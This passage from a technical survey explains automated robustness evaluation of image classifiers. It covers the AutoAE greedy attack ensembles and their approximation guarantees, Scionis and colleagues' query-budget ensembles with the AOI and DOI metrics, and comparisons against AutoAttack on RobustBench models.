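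The confidence-threshold defense comes from Stutz and colleagues, who trained a model to be unsure about altered pictures. For a change δ, the training target is a mixture of the right label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ. The weight is

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰.

Halfway to the limit, λ is already about 0.001, so the model learns to spread its probability almost evenly across the classes. It then rejects any picture for which its highest probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the unaltered pictures it classifies correctly.

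An attacker now needs a picture that makes the model both wrong and confident. Maximizing cross-entropy only lowers the probability of the right class, so it can produce pictures that the model rejects. Stutz and colleagues wrote an attack that raises the highest wrong-class probability, takes a step only if it helps, and otherwise shrinks the step. This attack alone reduced accuracy to 36.9%, and adding their other attacks reduced it to 31.6%.

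The program found much the same idea. It chose Square Attack, as Stutz and colleagues had, and APGD with the hinge loss on probabilities, which raises the best wrong-class probability above the right one. Three searched attacks left robustness at 39.54%, a weaker result than the human-made attack alone, but eight lowered it to 26.87%. Stutz and colleagues measured robustness on only 1,000 images, so their figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, too small to account easily for the gap of almost five points. The program succeeded here because the pool had a close substitute for each part of the expert attack, including APGD's automatic step size in place of the rule about shrinking steps.

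For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues removed NES from the pool because they knew that an attack of this kind had reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The program instead combined three versions of Square Attack with different losses and reduced accuracy to 2.31%. Square Attack also works without gradients, so it could partly replace NES. It was not enough on the version tested at 4/255, where Square Attack was available but accuracy stayed at 63.56% until NES had time to run.

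The third defense applies two tests to each picture. The model's answer has to stay stable under random noise, and a gradient attack has to be able to change that answer within a few steps. Ordinary pictures usually pass both. A confident adversarial example tends to fail the second test because it is too far from the boundary, and one that barely crosses the boundary fails the first. Tramèr and colleagues made a confident adversarial example x′ and searched along the line between it and the original,

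x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x,

for a point that passed both tests. If a point was stable but too far from the boundary, they moved towards the boundary, and if it was unstable they moved away. The defense's accuracy fell to 0%, and it detected none of the attacks.

The program could not have built this attack because its grammar has no rule for taking an attack's output and moving it part of the way back. It found PGD with the L1 loss instead. Yao and colleagues explain that this attack's weakness helped, since it did not make the model overconfident. The attack reduced accuracy to 3.07%, which shows that the defense fails. But a defense with the same kind of weakness could have kept a much higher score if the program's available attacks could not exploit it as easily.

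These comparisons test the search with one technique missing at a time. The search still benefited from hindsight, because Yao and colleagues built the rest of the pool from attacks that experts had already used to break defenses, including several of the 24. Thermometer encoding is the clearest example. Athalye and colleagues invented BPDA partly to break it, and the program could then use BPDA. Success on such a defense shows that the program can choose the right known technique without an expert's help. It is weaker evidence that the program can break defenses that require new techniques, which Yao and colleagues expect people to keep inventing.

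## AutoAE: adding one attack at a time

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022; presented at AAAI 2023) introduced AutoAE, a simpler method than Mao and colleagues' genetic algorithm or Yao and colleagues' search. (This is not the Liu behind Adaptive Auto Attack.) Unlike those methods, AutoAE guarantees a result close to the best its pool of attacks could give. It builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that breaks the most additional images per attack step. On 45 models from RobustBench, its ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack and the searched chains in all but one case, usually by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

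### The greedy rule

The program starts with an empty ensemble, a pool of attacks and a set of images that the model classifies correctly. Each option is an attack together with a number of steps t. If Q(E) is the share of images that ensemble E breaks, the program adds the option with the highest

[Q(E plus the option) − Q(E)] / t.

If two options tie, AutoAE takes the one with fewer steps. It stops when no option breaks any more images, or when the best option would push the total number of steps over a limit the user sets. It then deletes any entry whose attack also appears in another entry with at least as many steps.

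Here is an invented example with ten images and three attacks, each of which can run for 20 or 50 steps. The last three columns show how many more images are broken per step in each round, with the winner in bold.

| Option | Images broken | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 steps | 1, 2, 3, 4 | **0.20** | 0 | 0 |
| A, 50 steps | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.12 | 0.04 | **0.04** |
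| B, 20 steps | 1, 2, 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B, 50 steps | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C, 20 steps | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C, 50 steps | 4, 7, 8, 9 | 0.08 | **0.06** | 0 |

After three rounds only image 10 is left, and no option breaks it, so the program stops. It deletes the 20-step run of A because the 50-step run of A breaks the same images and two more. The final ensemble is C and A with 50 steps each, and it leaves 10% robust accuracy. With 50 steps, B breaks as many images as C, but A and C together already break every image that B breaks.

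Liu, Peng and Tang write that the deletion doesn't weaken the ensemble, which is true if a longer run breaks every image that a shorter one does, as in the example. This may not hold for APGD, because it schedules its step-size checks according to the total number of steps. A 32-step run of APGD therefore differs from the first 32 steps of a 160-step run, and it may break an image that the longer run misses.

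Because the attacks run separately, the program can try each option once, record which images it breaks, and do the rest by arithmetic. Five attacks with eight possible step counts make only 40 options. Mao and colleagues' ℓ∞ space had about 36 million distinct chains, and each new chain needed its own run. (The greedy method that Scionis and colleagues published in 2026 uses a similar rule, but charges only for the extra queries when it extends an attack already in the ensemble.)

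### Where the 63% comes from

The guarantee depends on two properties of Q. It is monotone, meaning that an extra attack never lowers the success rate, since an image stays broken once any attack breaks it. It is also submodular, meaning that an attack adds no more to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it, because the smaller one also misses every image that the large one misses. In the example, the 50-step run of C breaks four new images at the start but only three once A is in the ensemble. Both properties require an attack to give the same result whatever else is in the ensemble, so Liu, Peng and Tang fix each attack's random seed.

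Now let T be the number of steps AutoAE has used when it stops, counted before any deletions, and let Q* be the highest success rate that any ensemble from the pool can reach in T steps. Suppose AutoAE has so far reached Q, leaving a gap of Δ = Q* − Q. Adding the whole of the best ensemble would close this gap at a cost of T steps, for an average gain of at least Δ/T per step. By submodularity, the best ensemble's attacks gain at least as much when each is added separately to the current ensemble as they do together. At least one of them must therefore gain Δ/T or more per step, and AutoAE picks an option at least that good. If the option takes t steps, the gap shrinks to at most

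Δ × (1 − t/T).

Each round of t steps leaves at most a fraction 1 − t/T of the gap between AutoAE's success rate and the best possible rate, Q*. Since 1 − t/T is never more than e^(−t/T), and the steps of all rounds add up to T, the final gap is at most Q*/e. AutoAE therefore reaches at least (1 − 1/e)Q*, or about 63% of the best possible rate.

This is a special case of a theorem that Streeter and Golovin proved in 2008 in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*. Their theorem covers dividing time among several activities, such as running different programs for solving hard logic problems. They also note that guaranteeing any better fraction is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to do so for the general problem.

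For measuring robustness, though, 63% is a loose guarantee. If the best ensemble could break 50% of a model's images, the theorem would guarantee only that AutoAE breaks 31.6% of the images. The measured robust accuracy could then be 68.4%, when the best ensemble would give 50%. Typical differences in the experiments are hundreds of times smaller than this 18.4-point gap, so the theorem can't explain why AutoAE does well.

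The guarantee also applies to the steps the program used, which may be far fewer than the user allowed. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and the pool has a one-step attack that breaks one image and a 100-step attack that breaks 50, all of them on its last step. AutoAE adds the one-step attack because it breaks more images per step. The 100-step attack no longer fits within the limit, so the program stops with one broken image. That is the best possible result for one step, but the 100-step attack would have broken 50 images within the user's limit.

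Q* is only the best result that this pool of attacks can achieve on these images against this model. If every attack in the pool needs gradients and the model masks them, Q* may be close to zero. AutoAE could then build the best possible ensemble and still make a fragile model look robust. The theorem also doesn't cover running the finished ensemble on a different model, which Liu, Peng and Tang did in nearly all their tests.

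### The factor of four

The second guarantee is that, with no step limit, AutoAE's ensemble takes on average at most four times as many steps to break an image as the fastest possible ensemble. For any ensemble, this average is the sum of the shares of images still unbroken after 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on.

To see where the four comes from, suppose a share R of the images is still unbroken and AutoAE's next choice breaks a further share s of all images per step. No ensemble can add to AutoAE's successes faster than that, so the best ensemble, starting from nothing, must leave at least R/2 unbroken after R/(2s) steps. AutoAE's total is the area of a set of strips, one per round, each R/s steps wide and as high as the share of images broken in that round. Streeter and Golovin show that the same strips, at half the width and half the height, fit under the curve of the best ensemble's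 unbroken share, so the best total is at least a quarter of AutoAE's.

On a robust model, however, many images survive every attack in the pool. Their survival time is infinite, so the average is infinite for every ensemble and the bound is uninformative. The bound becomes useful only if one leaves those images out, which doesn't change the order in which AutoAE adds attacks.

### Why the argument fails for chains

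An attack's effect in a chain depends on the attacks before it. An attack may lower accuracy more late in the chain than it would alone, which submodularity rules out. In the example from Mao and colleagues, FGSM alone lowered the model's accuracy by at most 25 points, from 90% to no less than 65%. When run on the output of the spatial attack, it lowered accuracy by at least 35 points, from 65% or more to 30%.

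Without submodularity, adding one attack at a time can miss a good combination. Suppose attack A breaks no images but moves many close to the decision boundary, where attack B can break them. AutoAE would score A zero and never add it, so it would never try B after A. A genetic algorithm that tests whole chains could find the pair, but isn't guaranteed to.

Chains can also fail to be monotone. Streeter and Golovin's theorem requires that adding attacks at the beginning or end of a sequence never makes it worse. Keeping every intermediate image, as Mao and colleagues do, guarantees this for attacks added at the end, but an attack added at the beginning can still move an image to a place where the later attacks fail. Running all seven sub-policies of a three-attack chain fixes this too, but it doesn't restore submodularity.

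A chain may find adversarial examples that none of its attacks can find alone from the original image, and AutoAE's guarantee is only relative to other ensembles, so chains are not necessarily weaker than ensembles.

### The two ensembles

Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for ℓ∞ limits and one for ℓ2. Their pool had 11 attacks: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB, the Carlini-Wagner attack and MultiTargeted, plus DDN for ℓ2. They set a limit of 1,000 steps and scored the options on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used two older adversarially trained models, which ranked 49th (ℓ∞) and 14th (ℓ2) on their respective leaderboards, to test whether an ensemble built on a weak model would work on stronger ones.

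| Limit | Attacks and steps |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | APGD with cross-entropy, 32; FAB, 63; APGD with DLR, 160; MultiTargeted, 378 |
| ℓ2 | APGD with cross-entropy, 32; DDN, 625; APGD with DLR, 32; MultiTargeted, 63 |

The ℓ∞ ensemble resembles AutoAttack without Square Attack. The pool didn't include Square Attack or any other attack that works without gradients. This matters little on RobustBench, which mostly excludes models with useless gradients, but it would matter a lot against a defense such as k-winners-take-all.

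The step counts may also be misleading. Liu, Peng and Tang took MultiTargeted from Mao and colleagues' code, in which every step requires nine gradient evaluations, one for each wrong class. They treat a step and a gradient evaluation as the same thing and don't say whether the 378 steps include all nine classes. If they don't, the greedy rule counted only a ninth of MultiTargeted's gradient evaluations, and the ensemble is several times slower than it looks.

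### Results on 45 models

They then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 leading models from the January 2022 leaderboards. The drops in this table are in percentage points relative to AutoAttack.

| Test | Models | Lower than AutoAttack | New lowest figure | Median drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.28 |
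| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

AutoAE never did worse than AutoAttack. On the top CIFAR-10 model, it lowered robust accuracy to 66.53%, compared with 66.58% for AutoAttack, a net gain of five images in 10,000. On another model, it reached 60.32%, compared with AutoAttack's 60.41%. A searched chain beat AutoAE only on the ULAT model, where the chain reached 62.77% and AutoAE 62.79%. The best known figure for that model was 62.76%. AutoAE also missed the best known figure on one other model, reaching 64.22% rather than 64.20%, but neither AutoAttack nor a searched chain had produced that figure.

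The 29 new lowest figures are less impressive than they sound, because RobustBench relies on outsiders to submit results from stronger attacks, and for 23 of the 29 models the lowest figure on record was no lower than AutoAttack's. Adaptive Auto Attack had also reached 59.98% on AWP earlier in 2022, below the 60.00% counted as a new record for AutoAE.

A few drops are much larger than the rest. On one ℓ2 model, accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%, while the next-largest ℓ2 drop was 0.10 points. Liu, Peng and Tang don't explain the difference. AutoAttack may have overestimated this model's robustness, or the test may contain an error. Checking the adversarial examples would show which. The drop from 26.24% to 24.80% on an ImageNet model is easier to believe, because accuracy dropped by at least 0.18 points on all five ImageNet models. Mao and colleagues' chains had also produced larger drops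 on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Another result is probably a mistake. Liu, Peng and Tang built a new ensemble on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model and report that it cut accuracy to 46.3%, 20 points below the 66.53% from their standard ensemble. They take this as a sign that AutoAE works even better when it searches on a stronger model. But the only new attack in this ensemble is Carlini-Wagner, whose margin loss is close to losses the standard ensemble already used. Scionis and colleagues later ran a wide pool of attacks on a model by the same designers. Measured across a range of perturbation budgets, AutoAttack alone achieved 99.5% of what the pool did, which would be surprising if AutoAttack were missing a fifth of the images.

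### Chains and ensembles compared

Results for Mao and colleagues' method were available for 13 of the 45 models, and the method used a separate chain of attacks for each. AutoAE used the same ensemble for every model with the same kind of limit.

| Comparison on 13 models | Lower accuracy | Equal | Higher accuracy | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains against AutoAttack | 7 | 4 | 2 | −0.03 |
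| AutoAE against AutoAttack | 10 | 3 | 0 | −0.06 |
| AutoAE against chains | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.03 |

On these models, searching for a new chain of attacks for each model lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of three images in 10,000 compared with AutoAttack. AutoAE lowered it by another three without a new search, and building its ensembles took about half as many GPU hours.

A chain of attacks may have beaten AutoAE on a second model, which the count of 13 would not reflect. On the ℓ2 model ranked 14th, AutoAE and AutoAttack both left 69.24% accuracy, and the comparison gives no figure for a chain. Mao and colleagues had reported that their chain left 69.20% on an adversarially trained ℓ2 model, where AutoAttack left 69.26%. This is probably the same model, since the two AutoAttack figures are so close.

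AutoAE had a clearer advantage when the attacker made adversarial examples on one model and tried them on another. In six such tests, it left accuracy 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than AutoAttack did and 2.4 to 5.3 points lower than the chains did.

AutoAE's ℓ∞ pool included FAB and APGD with the DLR loss, which Mao and colleagues' pool lacked. Either attack could explain the three-image gap, so these results don't show that running attacks separately is better than chaining them. A fair test would give both methods the same pool and the same number of gradient evaluations.

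Liu, Peng and Tang also criticize the chain search for making the user decide how long the chain should be and how to weigh strength against computation when choosing from the Pareto front. Both criticisms are right in principle, but neither choice seems to have done much harm. Mao and colleagues probably gave computation too little weight to affect which chain won. Chain length mattered more, but the user sets only a maximum, since the identity operation lets the search return a shorter chain. Going beyond three attacks also added little.

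AutoAE has its own settings, including the step limit and the list of allowed step counts. It always ranks options by images per step, which fixes the trade-off between strength and computation. This saves the user a decision, but the rule can be a bad one, as the example with the 100-step limit shows.

### What a gain of five images means

For most of these adversarially trained models, AutoAttack already brought robust accuracy close to the lowest that any of these methods could reach. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) supports this with a different set of attacks. It reports a difference of less than one point between a single strong attack and an ensemble of 17 on the top CIFAR-10 models, although robust accuracy kept falling as the ensemble grew.

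Gains of this size rarely change a comparison between models. Replacing AutoAttack with AutoAE would swap only two pairs of adjacent models in the rankings across all four groups. In one pair, Geometry falls from 59.64% to 59.18%, which puts it below RST. Geometry's figure had also varied between Yao and colleagues' runs, so it seems to depend partly on chance.

The choice of test images can matter more than the choice between these attacks. Liu, Peng and Tang ran their ensemble on 5,000 ImageNet images and then on all 50,000. The five models' accuracies changed by 0.15 to 0.45 points, several times the typical gain on CIFAR-10.

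A designer who reports 66.58% instead of 66.53% therefore hasn't meaningfully misled anyone. We can be less sure that the true figure is close to either number, because AutoAE, AutoAttack and the chains all rely heavily on versions of PGD and may miss the same adversarial examples. AutoAttack and Yao and colleagues' one-second search did so on adversarially trained k-winners-take-all.

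## Ensembles fitted to a query budget

AutoAE reports robust accuracy at one ε, and its user can't tell how much lower the full pool of attacks would have pushed the figure on a new model. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues applied a similar greedy rule to the whole range of ε and to a fixed number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. They built ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. On models not used to build the ensembles, the largest ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack under ℓ2 limits and by 0.6 points more under ℓ1 limits, which cap the sum of all the changes to an image. Under ℓ∞ limits, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points less than AutoAttack.

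### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD, APGD and Square Attack look for any error within a given ε. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB or DDN, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, does this by changing ε during the run:

1. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets ε by estimating the distance to the decision boundary. The estimate divides the right class's lead over the best wrong class by the size of the gradient.
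2. It takes a gradient step that reduces the lead, then brings the picture back within ε.
3. If the picture fools the model, it saves the picture if the change is the smallest so far, and multiplies ε by 1 − γ. If the picture fails after an earlier success, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
4. It repeats this with a smaller and smaller γ, so that ε settles near the smallest value that works.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the correct class leads by 3 and this sum is 100, the estimated distance is 3/100 = 0.03 of the pixel range, just under 8/255.

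The attack returns a distance d(xᵢ) for each image, which is zero if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every ε:

ρ(ε) = (1/n) × the number of i for which d(xᵢ) > ε.

The distance the attack returns is either the true minimum or larger, so the whole curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Göpfert (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* as a replacement for reporting robust accuracy at a single ε.

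Minimum-norm attacks also have settings to search over. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) lets the user swap FMN's loss, optimizer and step-size schedule, then tunes each combination by Bayesian optimization. It scores each configuration by its median distance, the ε at which half the images become adversarial. Scionis and colleagues instead keep nearly all their attacks at default settings and search only over which attacks to run and for how long.

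### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues score an attack on the whole curve using a measure from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 implementations of existing attacks. Cinà and colleagues gave each implementation at most 2,000 queries per image and kept the smallest successful change it found. They ran fixed-ε attacks such as APGD at ten values of ε, first doubling or halving ε and then narrowing the search to find the smallest value that worked.

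The attack frontier is the best result per image from the whole pool:

d*(x) = the smallest d_a(x) over all attacks a in the pool.

The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) measures how close one attack comes to this frontier on a given model:

AOI(a) = [ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC_a] / [ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC*].

Here ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε_min is the smallest ε at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. AUREC_a is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε_min, and AUREC* is the same area for the frontier. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere has an AOI of 1, usually written as 100%.

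An invented example has four images that the model classifies correctly, with distances in steps of 1/255:

| | Distances for images 1 to 4 | Robust accuracy at ε = 3 | Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2, 6, 9, 12 | 75% | 50% | 81% |
| Attack B | 4, 5, 7, 10 | 100% | 25% | 88% |
| Frontier | 2, 5, 7, 10 | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Attack A is stronger at ε = 3 and attack B is stronger at ε = 8, so a comparison at a single ε could favor either one. The formula in effect gives an attack ε_min − d points for each image, or none if d is larger than ε_min. With ε_min = 10, A scores 8 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 13 points, B scores 14 and the frontier scores 16.

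The AOI depends heavily on the most robust image, because that image sets ε_min. Suppose the example had a fifth image that both attacks could break only at a distance of 100. A's AOI would rise from 81% to 98.7% and B's from 88% to 99.5%, although neither attack had improved on the other four. An AOI of 99% therefore doesn't mean that an attack finds 99% of the adversarial examples within some ε, and small differences near 100% can matter.

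None of the 102 implementations reached 100% on average across models. The best attack in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 was APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn, which reached 97.6%. Scores also varied widely between implementations of the same attack. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but 26% in the popular library ART, which made five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries before it could try smaller values of ε. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, one version of APGD scored 97% and another 39.1%. The difference Cinà and colleagues identified was that the better version used the DLR loss and the other used cross-entropy.

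### Dividing up the queries

The frontier takes too much computation to find for every new model. Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ pool contains the minimum-norm attacks FMN and PDPGD, and two versions of APGD_min, one for cross-entropy and one for DLR. APGD_min is their own variant of APGD that adjusts ε during the run, as FMN does. Each of the four attacks can run once in its basic form, five more times from random starts and nine times towards particular wrong classes. That makes up to 60 runs per image, each of up to 1,000 queries.

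The greedy program builds the ensemble from these runs, starting with none. In each round it adds a run or extends one, in blocks of 100 queries, choosing the change that raises the average AOI most per extra query. For example, it would add a new 100-query run that gained 0.3 points rather than extend an existing run by 200 queries for a gain of 0.4. It can add a random restart only after the attack's basic run is in the ensemble, and a run towards a less likely class can't be longer than one towards a more likely class.

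Every run follows the same 500-step schedule, and the program records the best distance so far every ten queries. A 700-query run is therefore identical to the first 700 queries of a 1,000-query run, and extending it can't lose a result. AutoAE's runs of APGD lacked this property. Being able to extend runs also makes the three ensembles nested, so an evaluator can stop at 4,000 queries and later continue to 8,000 or 12,000 without starting again.

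Once one attack has found an adversarial example close to an image, another attack can improve on it less, so the gains shrink as the ensemble grows, as they did for AutoAE. But AutoAE's guarantee doesn't carry over directly, because the rules about restarts and target classes can block a useful run until a less useful one has been added. Scionis and colleagues call their method a heuristic.

The program divided the ℓ∞ queries as follows, counting restarts and targeted runs:

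| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| APGD_min with cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGD_min with DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

At 8,000 queries, 70% of the total went to random restarts of APGD_min, so repeating a strong attack usually helped more than adding a different one. The ℓ2 ensembles are more varied. They leave out DDN, although it was in the pool and ranked first among single ℓ2 attacks in AttackBench. Presumably the other attacks already found most of the adversarial examples DDN would have added, an overlap that a ranking of single attacks doesn't measure.

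### New models

Scionis and colleagues used 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They built the ensembles on 17 models and held out the other 13 for testing. The average AOI on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points for every norm and every budget, so the program had not overfitted its choices to the 17 models.

However, the held-out models were similar to the others. Nine of the 13 come from the same paper or code release as one of the 17, and 12 of the 13 were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The small gap is good evidence that an evaluator can reuse the ensembles on another adversarially trained model, but weak evidence that they would work on a new kind of defense.

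Extra queries helped most in ℓ1. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average AOI on the held-out models from 97.83% to 98.94% in ℓ1, from 98.83% to 99.56% in ℓ2, and from 99.29% to 99.57% in ℓ∞.

With 12,000 queries, the ensembles' AOI matched or beat AutoAttack's on all 13 held-out models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens towards zero, the straight lines lie above it, which would make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is. The comparison at a single ε avoids this problem.

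### Against AutoAttack at the usual ε

The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For ImageNet it is 40, 3 and 4/255, in the same order. This table gives the ensembles' average lead over AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models, in percentage points of robust accuracy. A positive number means the ensemble was stronger.

| Norm | Lead with 4,000 queries | Lead with 12,000 queries | Models on which 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack | AutoAttack's average queries per image, by model |
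|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 219 to 3,682 |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 13 | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | −0.3 | −0.2 | 5 | 192 to 6,691 |

The number of queries AutoAttack uses varies because it drops each image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. The published averages closely fit a simple rule in which an image takes about 200 queries if AutoAttack breaks it early and about 9,750 if it survives every attack. AutoAttack therefore uses far more queries on robust models than on weak ones. On C6, a CIFAR-10 model that kept 66.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, it averaged 6,558 queries per image.

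The largest ensemble used more queries than AutoAttack did on any of the 30 models, so some of its lead may come from extra computation. The ℓ2 result doesn't depend on extra computation, because the 4,000-query ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points more than AutoAttack did on the seven held-out CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ training, where AutoAttack averaged between 5,872 and 7,006 queries in ℓ2. The ensemble also produced the whole curve rather than the single point that AutoAttack gave.

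Most of the ensemble's ℓ2 lead over AutoAttack comes from three ImageNet models, where it is 3.9 to 4.8 points. On the eight CIFAR-10 models it averages 0.7. None of the held-out models had adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. Five of the 17 construction models did, and on these the 12,000-query ensemble and AutoAttack never differed by more than 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000. So AutoAttack seems to overstate ℓ2 robustness mainly for models designed to be robust in another norm. This matters more for testing whether ℓ∞ training also protects against ℓ2 changes than for the ℓ2 leaderboard.

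The same pattern helps explain why ℓ∞ leaves so little room for improvement. Nearly all the held-out models were trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and researchers have used ℓ∞ more than any other norm to develop and test attacks. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are therefore close to their limit even with few queries. AutoAttack also has an advantage in a test at one ε because it uses all its queries at that ε. A minimum-norm attack that has found an adversarial example within 8/255 keeps using queries to shrink the change, which can't improve its score at 8/255.

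A loss of 0.2 points is two images in 1,000, so AutoAttack remains a sensible choice for an ℓ∞ test at the usual ε.

### Rankings that change with ε

Which model looks more robust can depend on ε, as Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) showed in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They tested small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their training method:

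| Training method | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranked first at ε = 1/255 and last at ε = 8/255. The figures come from PGD, so a stronger attack might change some of them, but differences of ten points or more are unlikely to be accidents. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one ε.

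Scionis and colleagues found the same problem in newer and larger models. When they varied ε in AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in ℓ∞. Some movement is inevitable over a wide range, because the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy when ε is close to zero and depends on a few surviving images when ε is very large. But some models also change places near the middle of the range.

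To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues compare each model with an imaginary best defense. For each image, this defense has the largest distance that any model in the set achieved. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best defense's curve. Four of the CIFAR-10 models show how much this can matter in ℓ2:

| Model | Norms used in training | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Place | DOI | Place |
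|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 looks mediocre at the usual ε, but it is much more robust than C19 to larger changes. A leaderboard that tested only at ε = 0.5 would not show this.

The DOI, though, gives equal weight to every ε up to the point where the best defense fails, including values that may allow changes large enough to alter what a picture shows. An evaluator whose threat model specifies an ε still needs the accuracy at that ε, which the full curve gives along with the DOI.

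### Rejecting a weak defense early

The nested ensembles can save queries when an evaluator only wants to know whether a new model beats an established one. Scionis and colleagues treat C9 as the new model and compare it with C6, which they had already tested with 12,000 queries. After 4,000 queries in ℓ∞, C9's accuracy is below C6's at every ε. At 8/255, for instance, C9 has 36.0% accuracy and C6 has 66.7%. More queries can only lower C9's accuracy, so the evaluator can reject C9 without running the remaining 8,000 queries per image.

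Scionis and colleagues conclude that C9 is less robust than C6. This is very likely, but the curves alone don't prove it, because C6's curve is also an upper bound on its true accuracy. They prove only that C9 can never match C6's current score. If C6 had masked its gradients from every attack in the ensemble, its true accuracy could be below 36%, in which case the evaluator would have rejected the better model. But AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, left C6 with 66.5%, so a hidden gap of 30 points is hard to believe.

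A high score under a short attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a low score is of vulnerability. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 42 general-purpose image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top. One encoder kept 60.1% of its correct answers under ten steps of PGD but only 8.4% under 200 steps, while another lost just two points. Across all 42, the score after ten steps was almost uncorrelated with the later fall (rank correlation −0.006).

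Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the same short test, which they call drift:

drift = (fall in the right class's lead under PGD − fall under one FGSM step) / fall that the gradient predicts for one step.

High drift means that PGD gained a lot after its first step. Median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later fall in accuracy. If there were only enough computation to retest 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that later lost at least 20 points, while choosing by the short test's score would find five.

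Ten steps of PGD are a far weaker test than the 4,000-query ensemble. Tripling that ensemble's queries lowered ℓ∞ accuracy at the usual ε by at most 0.6 points on any of the 30 models. On models like these, an evaluator who stopped at 4,000 queries would rarely have been misled about ℓ∞ robustness, but this is not guaranteed for a new model.

### What the frontier leaves out

An AOI of 100% means only that an ensemble performs as well as its pool of attacks allows. Adding a stronger attack to the pool can lower the AOI of an unchanged ensemble, so Scionis and colleagues published a fixed reference pool to keep scores comparable. Building the frontier also requires running the full pool on the reference models, which the query budgets don't include.

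The pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully test defenses with masked gradients or components that have no useful derivative. On such a model the frontier could be far too high, as with AutoAE's pool, and the ensemble could still score close to 100% when measured against that frontier. This could happen with a model like Yao and colleagues' adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model, whose accuracy stayed above 60% until a gradient-free attack had enough time to run.

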